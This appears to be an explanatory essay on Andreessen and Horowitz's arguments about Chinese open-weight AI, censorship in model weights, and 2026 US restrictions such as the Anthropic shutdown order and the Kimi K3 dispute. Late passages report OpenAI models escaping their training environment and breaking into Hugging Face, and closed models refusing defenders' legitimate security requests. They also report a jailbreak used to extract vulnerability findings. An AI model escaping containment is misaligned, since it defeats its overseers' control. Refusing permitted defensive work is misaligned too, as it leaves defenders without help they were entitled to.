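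Download counts are firmer evidence. In *How much of Silicon Valley is built on Chinese AI?*, published by ThePrint, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cited figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In early 2024 developers had downloaded Llama 10.6 million times and Qwen about half a million times. By the autumn of 2025 the totals were 346.2 million for Llama and 385.3 million for Qwen. More than 40% of new language models on the site were by then derived from Qwen, compared with 15% from Meta's models. Thorbecke also cited Airbnb's chief executive, who said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen for its customer service agent, which uses more than a dozen models.

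So Horowitz was right that China had taken the lead in open models. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, since a download may serve a million customers or sit unused. They also leave out closed models, which can't be downloaded and account for most of what ordinary people use. OpenAI alone reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. The claim in a16z's April 2026 notes that DeepSeek was "now running inside every major US company and university lab" is far stronger than any of these figures support.

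### Marxism as an exam subject

Andreessen thinks the spread of Chinese models matters because models carry values. He told Patel that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish papers with test results, as American companies do, but also report results on Marxism and Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine of China's leader. The Chinese models did very well on both. He said he wants his grandkids educated by "the other kind of model."

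DeepSeek's papers have no such line items, but they do report scores on C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects that Chinese researchers collected from school, university and professional examinations. The subjects include Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, as well as physics, accountancy and veterinary medicine. None is named after Xi, although the university course on Mao's thought also covers the party's later doctrines. DeepSeek gives only an overall score, 91.8% for R1 against 76.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so readers cannot tell how well R1 did on Marxism.

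Even a high score would not show that R1 is biased towards Marxism. Chinese students must take these courses, and many presumably pass without believing what they are taught. When C-Eval appeared in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score. MMLU, the American test C-Eval is modelled on, has questions on US history and foreign policy, and DeepSeek reports R1's score on it too.

Andreessen chose weak evidence for his claim, though better evidence exists. Chinese companies train their chatbots to satisfy the 2023 "core socialist values" rule, and there is a trace of this in the R1 paper. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of short factual questions, below V3's 68.0%. The researchers said that R1 had begun refusing some questions, which they did not list, after its safety training, and that it would have scored above 70% without that training.

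### Censorship in the weights

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in February 2026. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%.

Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice a slanted answer. CAISI looked for slanted answers in its September 2025 study, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so filters on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the result. The White House had asked CAISI to look for party talking points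 in Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the findings to warn against foreign AI, so the agency was not disinterested. Four times as often may also still be rare. But Pan and Xu found a difference in the same direction using a different method.

Chinese models can answer very differently depending on the language of the question. The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reproduces R1's answers when asked which country will lead the AI race. In English, R1 replied that the United States currently led in research and that China was the strongest challenger. In Chinese, it praised "the superiority of the socialist system with Chinese characteristics" and the correct leadership of the party. That is one example, but CAISI found a similar split when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025. The model was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English, Spanish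 and Arabic. If this holds generally, an American child with a Chinese AI tutor would encounter less of the party line than Andreessen fears, and a Chinese-speaking child in Malaysia would encounter more.

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to train the censorship out, as Perplexity, an American AI search company, did with R1 in February 2025. It had experts identify about 300 topics that Beijing censors, gathered 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer them. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered freely on a test of more than 1,000 examples and had lost none of its skill in mathematics. But in March TechCrunch reported that when an independent developer tested R1 1776 with 50 requests critical of governments, the model still refused many of those written in Chinese.

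The claim that weights carry values therefore holds up, with two limits. These values affect some uses far more than others. A startup that wants a model to repair its code will seldom ask about Tiananmen Square, though a history teacher might. The values are also easier to change in an open model than in a closed one, where customers must accept what the company decides. Someone who worries about Chinese values therefore has more reason to worry about a closed Chinese chatbot than about Qwen on an American server. Horowitz, however, worries mainly about open models, because those are the ones that spread.

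### Is China racing?

Some scholars deny that there is a race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the story of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the conclusion of his 2025 paper, that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also think that no such race has begun. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any mental task.)

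One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors gave much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and public services, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Beijing does take AI seriously, and Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that it was a "strategic technology". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, points out that the party deliberates in private, so outsiders have to infer its aims from what it publishes. The AI+ Initiative therefore does not rule out a secret AGI programme.

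This evidence is a real problem for the claim, made by many in Washington, that China is sprinting towards AGI. It is much less of a problem for what Andreessen was saying by 2026, because he had shifted his focus from who invents AI to whose models people use, and China may actually be competing over that. Its government wants AI in every factory, and its companies give their models away to the whole world. Luong describes Chinese policy as a bet on "ubiquitous adoption".

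Arbel and Tokson's objection applies to this version too. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads, so a leader's advances also speed up its rivals. OpenAI hid o1's method, but the release proved that such a model was possible, and DeepSeek had R1 four months later. Andreessen has long made a similar point about leaks to argue that secrecy is futile. He told Patel that Chinese versions arrive about two months after American ones, free or at a third of the price. If he is right about leaks, an American lead is brief however lightly Washington regulates, and losing a few months to safety testing matters correspondingly little.

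The one way a short lead could become permanent is if AI becomes good enough to improve itself and the leader pulls away. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips, factories and electricity to slow the leader until others catch up. Their forecast may be right, but people who expect fast self-improvement have a reason to care about a two-month lead, one that Andreessen does not give when he talks about platforms.

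### The AI Action Plan and the state laws

In 2023 Andreessen had not explained how open models would help against China, but by July 2025 an explanation was part of government policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", said that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". It also said that America needed leading open models "founded on American values". Transformer notes that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was formerly a general partner at a16z.

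The plan let developers decide whether to release their models, and mainly offered startups and universities easier access to computing power. In August the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to Ai2, a Seattle institute that builds fully open models. Luong puts the 2025 capital spending of four American technology companies at $350 billion or more. Those companies have commercial reasons to keep their best weights private, and the plan doesn't change those reasons.

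The administration and its allies pushed harder on the other half of the argument, that regulation would give China the lead. By then the rules in question were mostly state laws. In 2024, a website funded by a16z had warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote an industry leader who called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Action Plan then directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. Meanwhile, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched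 a political committee, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would help China overtake the United States.

Andreessen told Patel that there were "thousands of AI bills in the states" and that many were "quite scary". Most bills fail, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about a hundred AI measures that states adopted in 2025, many of them narrow. A startup that has to follow fifty different sets of rules has a fair complaint, but that complaint does not depend on competition with China.

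To make China relevant, the two founders would need to show that a state law slows American companies more than Chinese ones. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, offers some support for that claim. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Luong estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took five times that threshold and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max less than a sixth of it, so the law covers the American leader in Luong's comparison but not the Chinese one. However, it also leaves out nearly every startup. Covered companies must publish information about their models' safety and report serious incidents, and only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write a full safety plan. This is a small expense for a company that can afford such a training run, and it is hard to see how it would set the United States back two months.

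## Restrictions on American and Chinese models, June to December 2026

Andreessen and Horowitz had spent three years warning about limits Washington might put on AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed one, using its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The department cited national security but gave Anthropic no specific details, according to a Reuters report in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

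### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic had launched both models only days earlier. It offered Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted. Anyone could use Fable 5, which rerouted dangerous-looking requests to an older, weaker model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. According to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, the company switched both models off for everybody because it doesn't know which of its customers are foreign.

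The government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told it about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to make the model point out security flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and called the order "a complete overreaction", saying the report's contents would help defenders more than attackers.

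Anthropic had picked her as a reader, and officials may have had secret evidence, so her opinion doesn't settle whether the danger was real. But Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department gave no reasons even when it lifted the controls. Customers got both models back on 1 July, after 19 days.

This was a far heavier restriction than anything in President Biden's 2023 order, which had asked developers for reports. It also depended on the models being closed. The department could reach every user by instructing one company, but this would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

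### What Andreessen and Horowitz said about it

The two founders had endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, partly over AI. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, revisited the podcast in which they explained why. Andreessen read out the campaign's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order". Horowitz praised Trump's simple view of AI, which he recalled as "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". Horowitz also compared making rules in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that does 500 miles an hour.

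Masnick wrote that two years later the Trump administration was doing what Andreessen and Horowitz had wrongly accused Biden of doing, and that there were only "crickets" from either man. He concluded that they had only wanted access to power. That is a guess about motive, but the podcast lends it some support, since both men complained at length that Biden would not meet them.

Around the time of the order, Andreessen published a long satirical post about regulation on X, according to Coinlive, which was relaying the Chinese outlet Odaily. The post tells two stories. In one, regulators smother garage startups and would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. In the other, they bring order and safety, along with an enormous compliance industry. Odaily found no single conclusion in the post. Both stories seem to mock regulators, which would be in character for Andreessen, but they concern regulation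 in general and don't show whether he thought the Commerce Department should have shut down Fable.

He also had a more direct way to object. By then he sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast that the Washington think tank recorded with him. The notes on the conversation that a16z posted on 29 June (Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*) list export controls among the subjects and summarise his view that regulation, policy choices and infrastructure hold AI back. He may have argued against the order in private. An adviser to the president has reasons to object privately, so his public silence is hard to interpret.

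David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", openly defended the order, saying Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Techdirt contrasted this with his earlier complaint that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies". The charge of inconsistency looks strong against Sacks.

The positions can be reconciled. Horowitz had said in the same 2024 podcast that when things happen that need regulation, "then we should regulate them". On that principle, a government should leave models alone until somebody demonstrates a danger, and then act on it. The jailbreak was in a sense such a demonstration, but on the public evidence it showed only a handful of minor flaws that other models could also find. If that is enough to justify withdrawing a model from every customer, the principle gives AI companies very little protection.

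### Kimi K3

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable came back, the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the model's weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model yet built. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5,600 gigabytes, forty times as much as the Llama 2 model that fits on a USB stick. Anyone may download K3, but hardly anyone has the hardware to run it, so most users will rent it from a hosting company or Moonshot.

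Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days because it lacked the computing capacity to meet heavy demand, Caixin Global reported. American chip controls may have contributed to the shortage. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips serve the customers Moonshot can't.

K3 came third on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Axios put its price roughly 40% below those of American competitors, while Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, put it at about a third of theirs.

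Andreessen had said in February that Chinese versions of American models arrive about two months later, free or at a third of the price. Moonshot's K3 fits that quite well. It appeared about five weeks after Fable 5 but ranked below it, so Moonshot's real lag was longer than five weeks, though a ranking can't show how much longer.

Sacks saw K3 as proof that regulation was holding America back. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote on X, complaining that America was "tying itself in knots" with local bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He said America had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and could win AI the same way, with targeted measures against particular risks.

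K3 is poor evidence for this. The two models that outranked it were the two that Washington had interfered with in June, when the government also got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. A model of K3's size takes months to train, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before the Commerce Department intervened. Nusca also quoted Sacks blaming the safeguards that American companies build into their products: "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness". Sacks was criticizing Anthropic, which he had accused five weeks earlier of caring too little about safety.

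One part of his complaint deserves more weight. Since the June shutdown, customers everywhere know that they can lose an American closed model overnight without being told why. Axios listed regulatory uncertainty, cost and the wish for control among the reasons businesses are increasingly interested in open-weight models. A company that fears another such order has a sound reason to look at K3, and this time an American restriction would be the cause of its interest.

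### The distillation accusation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, because a closed company sells its model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called them a double standard and an example of "AI hegemony", Caixin Global reported.

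Fable 5 was available for far too short a time before K3's launch to be the source of most of what K3 can do. The public had been able to use it for less than three weeks in all, a few days in June and the first half of July. That was long enough to collect a useful set of answers. DeepSeek had trained its six small models on 800,000 samples, and a company could add a similar set in a late round of training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, but Kratsios named Fable in his accusation.

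If he was right, some of K3's skill came from an American model, so K3 is weaker evidence than Sacks suggested that China is overtaking the United States. That would also support Andreessen's earlier claim that secrets leak, although this leak did not require a spy or janitor to steal anything.

Horowitz had welcomed distillation in 2024. He said that Biden's officials believed only a few companies would ever have big models, and added, "They've never heard of distillation, apparently." He saw it as the way small companies keep up with large ones. That view makes it awkward to condemn distillation by a Chinese startup as theft, unless the offence is breaking the seller's terms of service. Weber and Renbarger were unsympathetic to the complaint because Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their own models on other people's work without permission or payment.

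The day after Kratsios spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions or a place on the Entity List could follow if the government confirmed a theft. The Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a foreign company, such as chips, but does not in itself forbid them to use what the company has published. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to deal with the company at all, so any business that had built on K3 would have needed legal advice.

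### Who wanted what

Few people in this dispute asked for an outright ban. Dean Ball of OpenAI expected something vaguer. He wrote that the government would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for anyone using Chinese models by telling every agency to issue informal guidance that spreads fear and doubt. Weber and Renbarger wondered whether he was predicting this or hoping for it. Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable".

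It would probably restrain legitimate users such as banks, which will drop a model if their regulators might one day object, but they are the users who least need restraining. Criminals who have downloaded the same model don't have that reason to stop using it.

Nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 22 July, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. Their new association was called "Little Tech", Andreessen and Horowitz's term from 2024. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of American startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nobody can check the figure of hundreds, but a ban would plausibly hurt startups and benefit those two companies, because a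 startup that loses a cheap model has to pay more for another one, and the closed American companies are the obvious sellers.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, led a second open letter two days later. It argued that open models serve security, innovation and technological independence, and, like the first letter, it favoured targeted rules over sweeping ones. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it can sell chips to anyone who runs them. The first 25 organisations to sign included Meta and Microsoft. Within days there were 132, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, Caixin Global reported. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so a letter it was willing to sign probably left out the hard questions.

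Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that he agreed with much of it but disputed that open weights inherently make security easier. He feared that China might build models stronger than America's and use them for a lasting military advantage or for repression at home. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for frontier models. None of these measures would ban open weights, although a mandatory test could stop an American company from publishing a model that failed it.

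Horowitz gave an interview on 26 July titled *The Fight Over Open Source AI*. According to a16z's summary, he discussed the push to restrict open models and what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate, and argued that open source is critical for security, innovation and competition.

### Does this fit the warning about Chinese weights?

In April, a16z's notes on another Horowitz talk had described American policy as "handing cultural dominance to Beijing's weights". According to the notes, the values in those weights would shape how billions of devices treat subjects such as Tiananmen Square and free speech. Three months later, when the best open model was Chinese, Horowitz was defending open models.

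The two positions are compatible. A US ban would not stop a ministry in Jakarta or a school in Nairobi from running K3, and adoption abroad is how a world built on Chinese AI would come about. The ban would raise costs for American startups while leaving the foreign market to Moonshot. If the aim is for other countries to choose American models, someone has to make American open models that are good enough, and Horowitz has asked for that.

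But his premises also support a decent argument for a ban, and neither founder has taken up that argument in public. An American company that gives its weights away has to make money from something else, such as hosting. As long as startups can use K3 for free, fewer of them will pay for the American alternative, and investors have less reason to fund it. Governments have often protected young industries from foreign competition for this reason. A ban would protect Anthropic and OpenAI first, though, because they already have the products.

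Horowitz's firm, a16z, would lose money from a ban on Chinese models, though that doesn't make him wrong about bans. The firm is an investor in OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to whichever model suits them and was in talks to sell itself for $10 billion. Weber and Renbarger counted OpenRouter among the companies that gain from cheap Chinese models.

He can't easily hold both views without softening one. If Chinese weights help Beijing achieve cultural dominance, letting American companies build their products on them is a serious concession. The evidence on censorship supports the milder view that American companies can use the weights safely, because they can run the models at home and train out much of the censorship. If that is right, the April notes overstated the danger.

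### The safety case against open weights

Amodei worries less about values than about misuse. Users can train away a model's refusals once they have its weights, and nobody can recall the copies. He named cyberattacks and biological weapons as the dangers.

When the government decided in June that Fable had a dangerous flaw, Anthropic could switch the model off the same day. If somebody found a much worse flaw in K3, Moonshot could fix the version on its own servers but not the copies other people had downloaded. The Trump administration had treated a jailbreak of Fable as a matter of national security, and about six weeks later K3, which scored not far below Fable on a general index, was free for anyone to download. A general index doesn't measure skill at hacking, so K3 may have been much less dangerous than Fable. But if the June order was justified, free copies of a model with Fable's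 abilities would be a far bigger problem than the one the order solved.

A few days before Moonshot published the weights, defenders of open models gained a good argument when OpenAI announced that some of its newest models had escaped their closed training environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In Weber and Renbarger's account, Hugging Face's security team tried to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to counter the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards misclassified the requests as hacking. The team then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

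A closed company could fix that failure by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But the vetted organisations that relied on Mythos lost it on 12 June along with everyone else. Masnick noted that the National Security Agency had itself been finding Anthropic's models useful. A defender with the weights on its own machines wouldn't lose access this way, and the weights could just as well be American.

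The argument that open models help defenders is weaker for biology. In software, a model that finds a vulnerability can help fix it within hours, so making it widely available may well favour defenders. Nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly. An open model that gave real help in making one would do more harm than good, even if every hospital had a copy. The security case for open weights therefore depends on what a given model can do, and the only way to find that out before release is to test it.

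None of this makes a good case for banning Chinese models in the United States. The danger comes from publication, and as Axios pointed out, American regulators can't directly stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing. A ban would prevent Hugging Face's security team from using K3, while the attacker would still have it. Mandatory American tests wouldn't bind Moonshot either. Of Amodei's requests, only those on chips and distillation would affect what Chinese laboratories can build. If those fail, the remaining option is for Beijing to restrain its companies, either on its own or under an agreement.

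### Washington's review of American models

Shortly before the June shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* called it a worse version of what investors had attacked under Biden. The administration had initially promised light regulation, but The Information reported that models such as Mythos had since alarmed bank executives, intelligence agencies and others.

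By October it seemed doubtful that the framework was voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, argued that the framework, the action against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6 together amounted to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the framework worked.

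Andreessen's most careful criticism of Biden's order had been that it let agencies claim authority over AI in undefined ways. That criticism applies more strongly here, because a company can't prepare for a test if the government won't disclose its terms. In June, Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks saw this as an approval requirement that Beijing would never submit to. A startup could still plan for a published test more easily than for an unexplained order issued on a Friday evening.

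Thirty days is also about half of the lead, which Andreessen puts at two months. The effect of the wait depends on whether the race is for customers or for better technology. A company can't sell a model while it is under review, and a Chinese competitor may win customers in the meantime. But the company can still use the model for its own research, so a month's review reduces its technological lead much less than its sales.
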